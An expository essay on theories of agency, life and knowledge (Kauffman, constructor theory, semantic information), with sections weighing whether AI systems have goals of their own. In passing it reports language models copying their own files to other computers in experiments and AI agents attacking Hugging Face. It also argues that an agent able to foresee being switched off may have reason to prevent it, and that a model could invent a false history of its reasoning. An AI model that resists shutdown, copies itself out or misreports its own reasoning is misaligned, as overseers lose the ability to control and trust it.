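Kauffman's example is a hypothetical mixture of chemicals containing a six-letter strand of DNA, CCGCGG, and a supply of two three-letter pieces, CCG and CGG. C pairs with G, and paired strands run in opposite directions, so the pieces line up along the strand in the right order to form a second CCGCGG. The strand also speeds up the reaction that joins them. Günter von Kiedrowski had made a self-copying strand of this kind in 1986.

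Without a further source of energy, the mixture would approach equilibrium, where strands fall apart as often as pieces join. Kauffman therefore couples the copying to the breakdown of pyrophosphate, two phosphates joined together. The breakdown releases free energy and drives the production of extra strands. In a second reaction, light excites an electron, and the energy the electron loses as it falls back rebuilds the pyrophosphate.

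The two reactions have to alternate. Phosphate makes the DNA strand a better catalyst, so copying starts slowly and speeds up as phosphate accumulates. Pyrophosphate blocks the catalyst that rebuilds pyrophosphate, so rebuilding starts only once pyrophosphate has run low. Phosphate therefore moves around the loop mostly in one direction, which breaks detailed balance. Kauffman and his colleagues wrote equations for the mixture and found that it behaves as described, but by 2003 nobody had combined a self-copying molecule with a molecular motor in the laboratory.

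A firework also does work, but only once. A cycle returns the machinery to its starting state, so it can do work again for as long as energy arrives. A cycle has to link a process that happens by itself to one that does not. In an engine, hot gas pushes the piston out, and something must push it back. In Kauffman's mixture, pyrophosphate breaks down by itself, and light drives the reaction that re-forms it. Without that reaction, the pyrophosphate would run out and the extra copying would stop.

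The timing also matters. Kauffman imagines an engine with a handle that a person uses to move the cylinder between a hot body and a cold one at the right moments. Gears and valves control the timing in a real engine, and phosphate and pyrophosphate control it in the mixture by affecting the catalysts. He argues that we have theories of matter, energy, entropy and information but none of this kind of organization.

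The mixture satisfies the definition, but it does nothing like a bacterium turning toward glucose. It has no boundary or sensors and cannot move toward light or fresh DNA pieces. An observer could equally well say that its goal is to copy DNA or to absorb light.

### Work and constraints

Kauffman's more influential idea is that it usually takes constraints to do work and work to build constraints. He adopts the chemist Peter Atkins's description of work as energy released in a constrained way, so that it goes into a few kinds of motion instead of many. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) illustrates this with a cannon. Gunpowder that explodes in the open pushes air in every direction, but inside a cannon the barrel directs much of the energy into the ball. The barrel is a constraint, and someone had to do work to make it. Kauffman allows for exceptions, because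 some structures, such as lipid membranes, form by themselves as a system loses energy.

The work a cell does produces more of the cell, whereas firing a cannon does not produce another cannon. For example, suppose two molecules in a cell can react with each other in three ways. The cell uses energy to link amino acids into an enzyme that speeds up only one of these reactions. A product of that reaction may then open a channel in the cell's membrane and let in ions, which can cause further work and construction. Kauffman describes this chain as continuing until the cell has built a rough copy of itself.

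In 2015, Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio described this organization more precisely as closure of constraints. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) explain in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that a constraint alters a process but does not change while the process runs. An enzyme comes out of a reaction intact, and blood vessels keep their shape as blood flows through them. Both wear out over longer periods. A system has closure of constraints if its constraints depend on one another for their upkeep. For example, the heart pumps blood through the vessels, and the blood supplies the cells that repair both the vessels and the heart.

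Closure provides a standard of success that no observer has to choose. If an animal's blood vessels fail, the repairs stop and the animal ceases to exist. Closure is therefore a better basis for goals than the shape a drive happens to give matter. But it directly explains only goals connected with survival, so it doesn't directly explain the goal of a hunger striker, who pursues it by letting the body's upkeep fail.

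In 2006 Kauffman and the philosopher Philip Clayton expanded the definition to five conditions:

- reproduction in which the products speed up their own formation
- work cycles
- boundaries around the individuals that reproduce
- work that builds constraints, which make further work possible
- choice and action that have evolved to respond to food or poison

They believed that these conditions were together sufficient for a minimal form of biological agency. The boundary and the response to food supply what the DNA mixture lacked. However, a definition of agency ought to explain terms such as "choice" and "action". One can restate the condition physically by requiring that the system respond differently to food and to poison, and that natural selection produced the difference. But then a cell that chemists assembled to match a bacterium molecule for molecule would not be an agent, because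 it did not evolve.

### Mules, factories and flames

A mule looks for food and avoids danger, but it is nearly always sterile, so it doesn't meet the reproduction requirement. Kauffman could reply that its cells divide, but *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) points out that heart and brain cells stop dividing after their early development and are still autonomous living agents. Another reply is that an agent only has to descend from things that reproduced, but then agency would depend on a system's ancestry rather than its present physical state.

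If the definition did not require self-reproduction, a hurricane would count as an agent. *Emergence Explained* uses hurricanes to show that a system can perpetuate itself without reproducing. A hurricane also carries out a work cycle. Air takes up heat from the ocean, rises, loses heat high in the atmosphere and sinks again, and this cycle drives the winds.

Self-repair is a more promising criterion for agency than self-reproduction. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) favours the autogen, a hypothetical system proposed by Terrence Deacon. Its reactions produce both catalysts and molecules that assemble into a shell around them. If the shell breaks, the catalysts spill out, the reactions resume and a new shell forms. If the fragments drift apart, more than one may form a complete shell, so replication is repair that happens in several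 places. England's bound on the heat released by copying then covers a special case of repair. Mules and brain cells repair themselves, so they would qualify as agents under this criterion.

Flames reproduce in a loose sense by spreading, but burning wax is not a cycle, because each molecule burns only once and nothing in the flame restores it. A strict reading of the definition might still admit a fire in a closed room, because the air above it rises, cools, sinks and returns, and can do work on the way by turning a paper spiral. The definition excludes the fire only if it also requires the system to build and maintain the structures that carry out the cycle.

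López-Díaz and Gershenson propose to test this by disrupting a constraint and observing whether the system restores it. A candle flame does not grow a new wick if someone cuts off the old one, but a bacterium that loses the filaments it swims with grows new ones. A hurricane is harder to classify because the ring of thunderstorms around its eye sometimes breaks down and a new one forms. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that vortices, like flames, do not produce their own constraints. That is right if the ring is simply part of the wind, but less clear if it is a structure that channels the wind. They accept that any claim of closure depends on the boundary and timescale the investigator picks.

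A self-copying factory would meet Kauffman's original definition of an agent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine. It has a builder that makes whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint of the whole machine, then has the builder construct a new machine from one copy. The new machine receives the other copy. A factory of this kind powered by engines would reproduce and carry out work cycles, even if it had no sensors and simply filled a field with copies until its materials ran out.

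Kauffman would probably accept this result. He expected people to build autonomous agents within decades, and in Metanexus' *Investigations* he imagined "self-reproducing chemical robots able to build things". His definition therefore allows some machines to be agents, but it excludes a language model that copies its own files to another computer, as some have done in experiments, because copying them requires an operating system and hardware that the files do not contain.

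### Can an algorithm want anything?

Roli and colleagues use closure of constraints to argue that AI based on algorithms cannot achieve general intelligence. An organism has to maintain itself, so some things are good or bad for it. An algorithm does not have to maintain itself, and they conclude that "algorithms cannot want anything".

Roli and colleagues connect this to a second argument, about the uses of objects. Someone can use an engine block as a paperweight or crack coconuts on its corners. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance or deduce one use from another. They claim that an algorithm can only make deductions from the categories it starts with, so it cannot discover a use that those categories do not already imply.

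Their example is a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. Random movements might reveal that the block is hard and sharp, but the robot would not know that these properties matter and that moving the block to the left does not. If the solution required several such discoveries, the robot could not tell whether it was getting closer. They conclude that only luck or earlier programming could lead it to the answer.

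This argument does not identify any task that a machine could never do. Roli and colleagues accept that one can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it had left out, and claim only that no model will ever include every behaviour. A program could therefore find any particular use that a person finds. Roli and colleagues could reply that the use was already implicit in the program, but they give no independent test of what was implicit in a person's knowledge of hard objects and coconuts.

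Luck is also less of an obstacle than they suggest. In his 2003 paper, Kauffman considers a Maxwell's demon with a hot chamber and a cold chamber that contain equal numbers of molecules. If the demon measures every molecule's position once, it cannot tell which chamber is hotter, because it needs two position measurements to find a speed. The problem is that the demon does not know what to measure. Kauffman's solution is that in nature random mutations lead to different measurements, and natural selection keeps the useful ones. A robot could likewise try things at random and keep what works, although this might be slow.

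Roli and colleagues also argue that inputs fully determine an AI system's outputs, so none of its actions come from the history of its internal organization. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replied that a language model has such a history, in the weights it acquired in training and the text it is processing. The reply is correct about memory, but it does not show that the model has closure of constraints, because a language model does not maintain the hardware that stores its weights.

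Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, adds that computers keep software and hardware as separate as possible, whereas organisms integrate the two, and that algorithms deal only with well-defined problems. He holds that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, even when they are as general as completing phrases in a language. This identifies a real difference between organisms and programs, because a bacterium's search for food keeps it in existence, while a chess program runs equally well whether it wins or loses. The difference remains even if natural selection also shaped the bacterium's goals from outside.

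### Four conditions instead of one

López-Díaz and Gershenson avoid a single line between agents and everything else by separating four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system rebuilds the constraints it depends on, using matter and energy from outside | A flame |
| Goal-directedness | Its processes favour states in which it can continue to exist | A machine whose target comes from a designer |
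| Agency | A structure that the system itself produces and revises adjusts its behaviour in light of possible futures | A system that only recovers after disturbances |
| Open-endedness | It can create new senses, actions and standards of success | A system that only adjusts settings within a fixed range |

Each condition builds on the previous one in the biological cases they focus on, but they call the order partial because other systems can meet some conditions without the others. For example, they discuss polymer bubbles that grow, multiply and may pass on variations, but have no known ability to anticipate. Reproduction is therefore not enough for agency on their theory, whereas it is half of Kauffman's definition.

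They also propose measurements. One concerns a system's "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into actions:

SCI = Σ W·m·f / Σ W

SCI stands for semantic closure index, and the sums cover all the interpreters. W is an interpreter's importance for the system's survival. The factor m is 1 if the system itself makes or maintains the interpreter and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and acting. A robot that could rebuild only one of its four equally important interpreters would score 0.25.

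To count as anticipating, a system must also have an internal state that improves predictions of its future survival over those based on its surroundings and reactions alone, and disrupting that state must make its behaviour less adaptive. These tests would distinguish a bacterium from a lake whose temperature happens to predict sunshine. López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge that their measures are preliminary, and they give the results they expect for various systems rather than data.

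A standalone language model does not meet the first condition. It does not make or maintain its hardware, power supply, training process, sensors or means of acting, and nothing it does sets a standard for its own survival. López-Díaz and Gershenson leave open the possibility of artificial agency, because closure does not depend on a particular material. A language model could become part of a larger system that repaired its own equipment and secured its own energy. The whole system, not the model, would then be the agent. If human technicians did the repairs, one would first have to decide whether they were part of the system.

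### Having goals and achieving them

Closure of constraints supports the claim that today's AI systems lack goals of their own, but it implies little about whether they can pursue goals effectively. A chess program can beat the best human players even though it has no stake in winning.

Jaeger's definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, so a system that doesn't do this fails the definition however capable it is. He accepts that algorithms may outperform humans at specific tasks, but he calls artificial superintelligence "an unrealistic myth" and argues that discussions of danger should concentrate on current narrow AI. Those conclusions require evidence about what AI systems can do, not about where their goals come from. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did not set their own goal.

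Roli and colleagues link the two claims by arguing that a system without goals of its own cannot tell what is relevant. But their robot already has a goal, because someone has told it to open the coconut, and an open coconut would count as success whoever set the task. The robot's difficulty is that it has too many possible actions to search through. Better search methods or more knowledge of objects could reduce that difficulty without giving the robot any needs.

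The origin of a goal may still affect how a system behaves. A bacterium's activity keeps it alive, whereas a chess program does nothing to stop someone from unplugging the computer. But an agent that can foresee being switched off may have a reason to prevent it, even if its only goal came from a user, because it cannot achieve that goal once it is off.

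## Is knowledge information that preserves itself?

Probably no molecule in a bacterium today was in its ancestor a million years ago, but many of its genes still have nearly the same sequence. Information therefore lasts longer than molecules in a line of bacteria. The physicist David Deutsch defines "knowledge" as information that keeps itself in existence. His definition is part of constructor theory, a proposal to restate the laws of physics.

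### Possible and impossible tasks

Physicists usually predict what a system will do from its initial state and the laws of motion. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) instead proposes stating the laws of physics in terms of which transformations can be caused to happen, which cannot, and why. A task is a transformation with a specified input and output. A constructor is anything that can perform a task and retain the ability to do so again.

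Iron, for example, speeds up the reaction that turns one nitrogen molecule and three hydrogen molecules into two ammonia molecules, and it can do this again with new molecules. No catalyst could make three ammonia molecules from the same ingredients, because that would take nine hydrogen atoms and there are only six. Chemists can state this law without mentioning iron, and Deutsch wants every law of physics to have this form.

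A heat engine works in a cycle, as Kauffman's agents do, so it is also a constructor. By definition, a constructor must still be able to perform its task after each run, so a machine whose battery will be flat after 1,000 runs is not one. It cannot perform the task after the last run, so it was not a constructor before that run and, by the same reasoning, it was not one before any earlier run. Deutsch solves this problem by counting the battery as one of the things the machine transforms.

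Real constructors make errors and wear out, so a task counts as possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably something could perform it. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) distinguishes possible tasks from processes that the laws of motion merely permit. For example, those laws permit ripples on a pond to converge and throw out a stone, but no machine could make this happen repeatedly using only the heat of the water.

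The theory also separates work from heat without choosing macrostates. A machine can raise one of two weights hanging at the same height by lowering the other, with no other effect, but it cannot heat one of two cups of water at the same temperature by cooling the other unless something else changes too. In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) use the possibility of such exchanges to define systems that can store and deliver work.

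### From information to knowledge

Deutsch and Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Information*, define information by two kinds of task. A set of states can carry information if it is possible to permute the states in every way and to copy each one onto another object. Heads and tails qualify because one can turn a coin over and set a second coin to match it. Some pairs of quantum states do not qualify because a device can swap them but no single device can copy both.

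This definition avoids a circularity in Shannon's theory, which assumes that a receiver can tell the possible messages apart. If we explain this ability by saying that the receiver ends up in a different state for each message, something must then be able to tell those states apart.

The definition also doesn't use probability. A deck of cards that always arrives in factory order has a Shannon entropy of zero. For Deutsch and Marletto, the order of its cards can still carry 226 bits, regardless of what anyone expects, because the cards could have been in any other order. But the 226 bits are only a capacity, and don't show whether the order has any effect.

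Information can also act as a constructor. A ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, follows the sequence of an RNA molecule, and the same molecule can then direct the assembly of another copy of the protein. Deutsch also gives an example that spans a longer time, the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved by replacing each plank as it decayed. Over many generations they would also have had to replace the scroll with the ship's design, and new people would have taken over the repairs. Only the design and the ideas that kept people repairing the ship would have lasted throughout.

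Deutsch defines knowledge as information that, once it exists physically in a suitable environment, tends to keep itself in existence. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he does not require that anyone know it.

### Why accurate self-reproduction needs a recipe

The physicist Eugene Wigner argued that organisms could hardly reproduce accurately under the known laws of quantum mechanics, because only a vanishingly small fraction of all mathematically possible interactions would make a complex organism copy itself. He concluded that the laws would have to be tailored to life. Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, replies that this reasoning would rule out every specialised machine. A rare interaction need not have an organism's design built into it if it consists of simple steps that could equally produce other things.

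Marletto then asks what accurate self-reproduction requires if the laws of physics contain no biological design. Under such laws, things that are abundant in nature, such as water, light and small molecules, can perform only simple tasks with limited accuracy, so they cannot produce a bacterium directly.

Suppose a factory nevertheless turns raw materials into cars. It must use simple steps, such as heating and cutting, that are not specific to cars. Something in the factory must therefore specify which steps to take and when, and Marletto calls this the recipe. The factory also wears out, so it has to renew its parts, including the recipe. If making a new recipe required a second recipe, that one would require a third, and so on. The factory must instead copy the recipe piece by piece, without using its meaning.

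For this copying to stay accurate, the recipe must consist of units from a fixed set, like letters. If each copy of a 10-centimetre rod differs from the last by a random 1%, the hundredth copy will typically be wrong by about a centimetre, and nothing about it will show the original length. A copier that allows only whole centimetres can correct each small error before the next copy.

A self-reproducer is a factory that makes another factory like itself. According to Marletto, it needs a recipe and a "vehicle" that copies the recipe and carries it out. In a bacterium, the recipe is DNA, and the vehicle includes the enzymes that copy DNA and the ribosomes that build proteins. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has the same two parts, and he showed that it works in a simplified world of cells on a grid. Marletto argues that under laws of physics without biological design, accurate self-reproduction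 requires these two parts.

Marletto considers a scanner that copies a whole bacterium point by point. Without a recipe, the scanner could not distinguish faults from features, so errors would accumulate. This part of the argument is less secure, because a body made entirely from a few kinds of standard brick could serve as its own recipe. A copier could correct a brick as easily as a letter in a recipe. She could reply that such a body is the same type of replicator as a DNA strand, but then the argument would show only that something digital has to be copied, not that the recipe must be separate from the vehicle.

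Natural selection can start without accurate copying. Short RNA strands that copy themselves badly could have formed by chance, and selection can act on them if each kind leaves at least one viable offspring on average. Kauffman's DNA mixture would belong to this early stage. Marletto concludes that life is possible under such laws but does not estimate how likely it is.

### What does the preserving?

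To count as knowledge, information has to last because of its own content. One way to test this is to change the content and see whether the new version lasts as well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do something similar when they scramble information to find out whether a system needs it to survive.

If knowledge is information that preserves itself, a gene that a bacterium needs to build its cell wall qualifies. If a mutation disables the gene, the bacterium dies and the mutated sequence disappears with it. But cells also copy long stretches of DNA with no known function. A mutated version of one of these stretches usually lasts as well as the original, so the sequence is information but probably not knowledge.

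Some crystals grow around a screw dislocation, a defect that turns a flat surface into a spiral ramp. New molecules attach easily along the edge of the ramp, so the crystal grows faster, and each new layer continues the defect. The defect helps to preserve itself. If "lit" and "unlit" count as two states of a candle wick, the lit state does too, because a lit wick melts its own fuel and can light another wick. Marletto describes crystals as crude replicators with no appearance of design. The distinction is sensible, but the definition of knowledge sets no minimum amount of information or accuracy that would exclude crystals and flames.

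A computer virus contains instructions that make a computer copy it. If someone removes them, the virus stops spreading, so it counts as information that preserves itself. A popular program also counts, even if it contains no such instructions, because people copy it for its usefulness and would stop if an update broke it. An app that a manufacturer installs on every phone and nobody opens does not count, because it would spread just as widely if it did nothing.

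A trained model's weights are the numbers that training adjusted and that determine its output. Engineers copy them to many machines because the output is useful, and would delete them if someone scrambled them. The weights therefore qualify as knowledge for the same reason as the popular program, even if the model does nothing to preserve itself.

Some genes depend on people to preserve them, as the program and the weights do. Most supermarket bananas are seedless, and the plants survive only because farmers replant their shoots. Farmers do this because people like the fruit, which depends on the plant's genes. One could object that the information in the program and the weights does not preserve itself because people preserve it, but the same objection would apply to the banana's genes.

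Deutsch's discussion of the ship suggests a better distinction. The ship's shape was fairly arbitrary, since the Athenians would have preserved a longer ship just as carefully. The ideas that persuaded them to preserve it were not, because different ideas might have led them to let it rot. Information can therefore count as knowledge even if others do all the copying, provided its content affects whether they copy it.

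### Knowledge without a bearer of goals

The definition applies to DNA, scrolls and computer files, which helps a theory that might have to cover both organisms and machines. It also gives a reason to distinguish a bacterium from a hurricane, since a hurricane has no recipe that it copies and carries out.

However, this definition of knowledge does not identify who or what has a goal. A cookbook may stay in print because its recipes work, but it has no goals. Knowledge can also conflict with the goals of the organism that carries it. Transposons are stretches of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in a genome, and many make extra copies of themselves, which sometimes harms the organism. Deutsch argues that nearly every possible transformation would happen only if people created the necessary knowledge and chose to apply it. A theory of agency has to explain that choice, which the definition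 leaves out.

The definition also lacks a measure. Marletto proposes measuring the appearance of design by counting the fine-tuned parts of a recipe, meaning those where almost any slight change would make the whole task much less accurate. A flame would score zero, but a bacterium and a car factory would both score highly, so this measures design rather than goals.

Marletto and colleagues write that the theory of knowledge is still under development. They conjecture that systems which deteriorate less in a noisy environment must contain more knowledge, and suggest testing this by exposing self-maintaining systems to heat, radiation or chemical disturbance. The test also requires a way to estimate knowledge, for which they suggest algorithmic complexity or the capacity to correct errors. Neither is satisfactory alone. A random string has high algorithmic complexity but preserves nothing.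 Error correction slows deterioration by its nature, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence for the conjecture.

Avoiding probability creates another difficulty. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (2015) likewise requires physical laws to refer only to what is possible or impossible, and Deutsch and Marletto allow probabilities only in higher-level descriptions. But Deutsch says that knowledge "tends" to preserve itself. A useful gene can disappear in a flood and a useless one can survive by luck, so an investigator has to compare how often each kind survives.

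### Objections and recent work

Constructor theory can define a task without a purpose, although *Ruliology* (2023) argues that the theory contains an element of purpose because it starts from an end goal, the thing to be constructed. If the theory did assume purpose, it would assume part of what an account of agency has to explain. But a task only pairs an input with an output, and iron catalyses the formation of ammonia whether or not anyone wants it. Deutsch also specifies that the "user" who supplies a constructor with materials need not be a person.

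Another objection is that nobody could test principles as general as these. When energy seemed to go missing in radioactive beta decay, for instance, Wolfgang Pauli saved the conservation of energy by proposing an undetected particle. Deutsch replies that one can protect any theory by changing other assumptions, but scientists should accept such a change only if it is a good explanation. Pauli's particle went on to explain other observations. This is a fair defence of general principles, but constructor theory still has to produce successful predictions of its own.

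Since 2024, work on the theory has mostly concerned its foundations. *Constructor Theory as Process Theory* (2024) translates it into a rigorous language of diagrams, which *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) develops further. In *Constructor theory of time*, Deutsch and Marletto (2025) ask how laws formulated without time can account for change and duration. Marletto and colleagues review a single-photon experiment showing that a task can be possible while its reverse is not, even under reversible quantum laws. The experiment did not test the theory's account of knowledge.

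### What Deutsch thinks AI lacks

Deutsch's view of AI does not follow from his definition of knowledge. DNA contains knowledge but cannot invent an explanation. In Sana Labs' interview *David Deutsch*, he says that humans are the only living species that can create explanatory knowledge, although Neanderthals must also have had the ability.

He thinks a computer could do it. One of his proposed principles is that a computer able to simulate any physical system is physically possible, and brains are physical systems. This contradicts Roli and colleagues, who hold that no algorithm can achieve general intelligence. In the talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* (Deutsch and Siskin), he called artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable but very hard, and argued that progress in AI is not progress toward it. He also holds that AGIs would be people, so restricting their thinking would be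 slavery.

The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning prompts into output. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a test in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. But a model trained on human writing could invent a plausible history for itself, so investigators would have to compare its story with a record of what it had done.

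*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* draws on Deutsch to argue that language models only remix their training data and never create new explanations. A single new explanation from a model would refute this claim, but it would not show that the model had chosen its own motivations, because a user could have set the problem.

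## Is an agent a system that needs information to survive?

Knowledge in Deutsch's sense can exist in a scroll or a computer file, neither of which has goals. Kolchinsky and Wolpert start instead from a system that can be harmed by being wrong about its environment, such as a bacterium that starves if it swims away from its food. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. They suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it is an agent.

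Mutual information alone cannot identify the information a system needs to survive, because it counts every correlation equally. A deep lake's temperature is correlated with tomorrow's sunshine, but the lake would still be a lake without that correlation. Many philosophers of biology use natural selection to distinguish meaningful information from mere correlation. A frog snaps at small dark spots, and on their account a spot means "fly" to the frog because snapping at flies helped its ancestors survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a definition that also covers protocells and organisms built in a laboratory, so they ignore ancestry and consider only how a system and its environment behave from a chosen moment onward.

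### Scramble and rerun

The theory works as a procedure:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment. Choose a timescale τ and an initial distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of system state and environment state at the start.
2. Choose a viability function V. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative Shannon entropy of the system's state at time τ, so viability is high if the system reliably stays within a small set of states.
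3. Run the system and record its viability at time τ.
4. Scramble some or all of the initial information, run the system again under the same laws, and record the new viability.
5. Among all the ways of scrambling that leave viability unchanged, find the one that removes the most information.

Scrambling uses coarse-graining. A function φ sorts the environment's states into groups, and the system keeps only its information about which group is the right one:

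p̂(x|y) = p(x|φ(y))

Here p(x|φ(y)) is the probability of system state x given the group that contains environment state y. Suppose a bird remembers which tree holds its store of seeds. If φ groups the trees by grove, scrambling the bird's memory leaves it remembering a random tree in the right grove. If every tree is its own group, scrambling changes nothing, and if all the trees form one group, the bird remembers a tree at random.

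Partial scrambling is necessary because a system may have far more information than it needs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a system that has 1,001 bits of information about its environment, one of which specifies where its food is. Scrambling everything would show that some of the information matters, but not that 1,000 bits of it are useless.

The results give four measures:

- The value of information is the viability in the original run minus the viability after full scrambling.
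- The amount of semantic information is the mutual information that remains in step 5.
- Semantic efficiency is the semantic information divided by all the mutual information.
- The thermodynamic multiplier is the value of information divided by all the mutual information.

The multiplier compares the benefit of information with the minimum work needed to acquire it. At a fixed temperature, acquiring a bit takes at least as much work as lowering the system's entropy by one bit, so the benefit exceeds that minimum when the multiplier is above 1. The multiplier can be very large. Suppose a hamburger with a million joules of free energy is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Without information, it misses the hamburger half the time and loses 500,000 joules on average. One bit of information prevents that loss, and at 300 kelvin that much energy could in principle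 remove about 1.7 × 10²⁶ bits of entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that acquiring the information may take more than the minimum work, and that something other than the system may supply it.

These definitions concern stored information, which the system already has at the start. A bacterium depends more on observed information, which it picks up as it goes along. Here Kolchinsky and Wolpert replace mutual information with transfer entropy, the new information that the system gains about its environment at each step:

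T = I(Y_t ; X_t+1 | X_t)

X_t and Y_t are the states of the system and the environment at time t. The scrambling now leaves the initial distribution unchanged and affects how the system responds to its environment at every step. Value, amount and efficiency are defined as before. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not define a multiplier for observed information, because the energy needed to acquire it depends on how the system makes measurements.

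Unlike empowerment, none of these measures requires anyone to identify the system's sensors and actions first.

### Five places to look for food

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the measures with a simulated agent in a row of five locations. Food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in location 3 with the food's true location as its target, moves one location toward the target at each step, and eats as soon as it is within one location of the food. It starves if it goes five steps without eating.

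The agent has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food. If the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without moving, so it doesn't matter which of the three it targets. Only the distinction between location 1, location 5 and the three locations in between affects its survival. These cases have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that has the same information but moves away from its target.

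| Measure | Agent that seeks food | Agent that avoids food |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Semantic efficiency | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Value of information | 22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |
| Thermodynamic multiplier | 9.5 | −5.9 |

The two agents have the same amount of semantic information, because the amount includes every bit that affects viability, whether it helps or harms. This allows for a system to be mistaken about its environment, a possibility philosophers usually require of anything with meaning. But it also means that we can tell whether a system is good at staying alive only from the value of its information, not from the amount.

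The value, however, depends heavily on the assumed entropy of a dead agent. The model sets this at 100 bits because there are many more ways to be dead than alive. With a random target, the food-seeking agent starves in 6 of the 25 combinations of food and target, and nearly all of the 22.1 bits come from those deaths. If the model had given death 1,000 bits, the value and the multiplier would both be roughly ten times as large, but the 1.37 bits would not change.

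An agent that went left when the food was in location 1 and right otherwise would never starve in this world, and it would need only 0.72 bits rather than 1.37. Scrambling can remove an agent's information but cannot change its rule for acting on that information, so the measure describes what a particular agent needs, given that rule.

### Foragers, daisies and drugs

The full procedure requires the probability of every joint state of system and environment, which is infeasible to obtain for anything complicated. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) made the procedure practical for a simulated forager. The forager moves across a plane at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. When its sensor detects food within a distance R, it turns toward the food, and it collects any food within a smaller distance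 r. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime.

They added noise to the sensor instead of coarse-graining. With noise η, the forager's heading is wrong by a random angle of up to 180° × η in either direction, and each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits of transfer entropy. They simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels. Moderate noise had almost no effect on lifetime, but it fell steeply once noise passed a certain level.

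Geometry explains the threshold. A forager that sets off at an angle θ to food at distance R passes within R sin θ of it, so it can still collect the food if sin θ is no more than r/R. The critical amount of information is therefore

T_c = log₂(π / arcsin(r/R))

If the forager can reach half as far as it can sense, it tolerates errors of up to 30° and needs log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits per detection. If it can reach only a tenth as far as it can sense, it tolerates less than 6° and needs about 5 bits. The formula does not include the forager's speed or metabolism. The threshold stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues gave the forager other ways of searching, including random walks and the mixture of short and long moves that some animals make.

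This is the clearest success of the theory so far, because it separates useful precision from wasted precision and derives the boundary from the forager's body. The same model also produces an awkward case. A forager with a completely random sensor still runs into some food by luck, and its expected lifetime is

V(0) = (time its initial fuel would last) / (1 − v/v*)

where v is its speed and v* is the speed at which each item of food provides enough fuel to run into one more, on average. At half of v*, a blind forager lives twice as long as its initial fuel would last. As v approaches v*, its lifetime grows without limit. A richer food supply lowers v*, so a forager in a rich enough environment needs no information at all. Its program and its sensor are the same as before, and it still turns toward every item of food it detects, but it no longer has any semantic information.

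*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) applies the theory to a model planet. Black daisies absorb starlight and warm the planet, white daisies reflect it and cool the planet, and both kinds grow best at the same temperature. As the star brightens, white daisies replace black ones, which keeps the temperature roughly steady. The model's four variables are the areas under black and white daisies, the planet's temperature and the star's brightness. The paper treats the daisies as the agent and the other two variables as the environment, which is one of 14 possible ways to divide them. It defines viability as the share of the habitable area that daisies cover.

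Viability rose sharply at about 2.5 and 3.5 bits of mutual information between daisies and environment. Sowinski and colleagues suggest that the higher value may be what a biosphere needs to get established and the lower one what it needs to last. They caution that the exact values depend on how finely they divided the variables, which capped mutual information at about 4.6 bits. They also omitted the scrambling step because it would have required too much computation, so they do not claim to have found a true semantic threshold. The omission matters because the area covered by daisies is always zero on a planet where they have all died, and a quantity that never varies carries no information about anything. Dead planets would therefore have low mutual information even if information had never helped daisies survive.

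In their review *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) mention similar results for networks of coupled oscillators, which pull one another into a common rhythm. Whether a threshold appears depends on how the oscillators are connected. The review also describes proposals to test the theory on synthetic cells, which chemists could design to respond to particular signals. So far the published applications are mostly calculations and simulations.

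In some of these applications, semantic information is no longer defined by the system's own survival. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues, 2025) describes synthetic cells that would detect signals from cancer cells and release a drug. Semantic information here is whatever the synthetic cell needs to complete this task, which its designers chose.

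Lekić and colleagues model the release of drug particles near a cancer cell. The cell is the system, and its viability falls from 1 toward 0 as it takes in more of the drug. They varied the release rate from 1,000 to 4,000 particles per second and calculated the channel capacity, the maximum rate at which the releases could transmit information to the cell. Raising the release rate by 37%, from 2,909 to 4,000 particles per second, lowered the cell's viability by only 0.01. They therefore take the semantic information to be 2.135 bits per second, the channel capacity at 2,909 particles per second.

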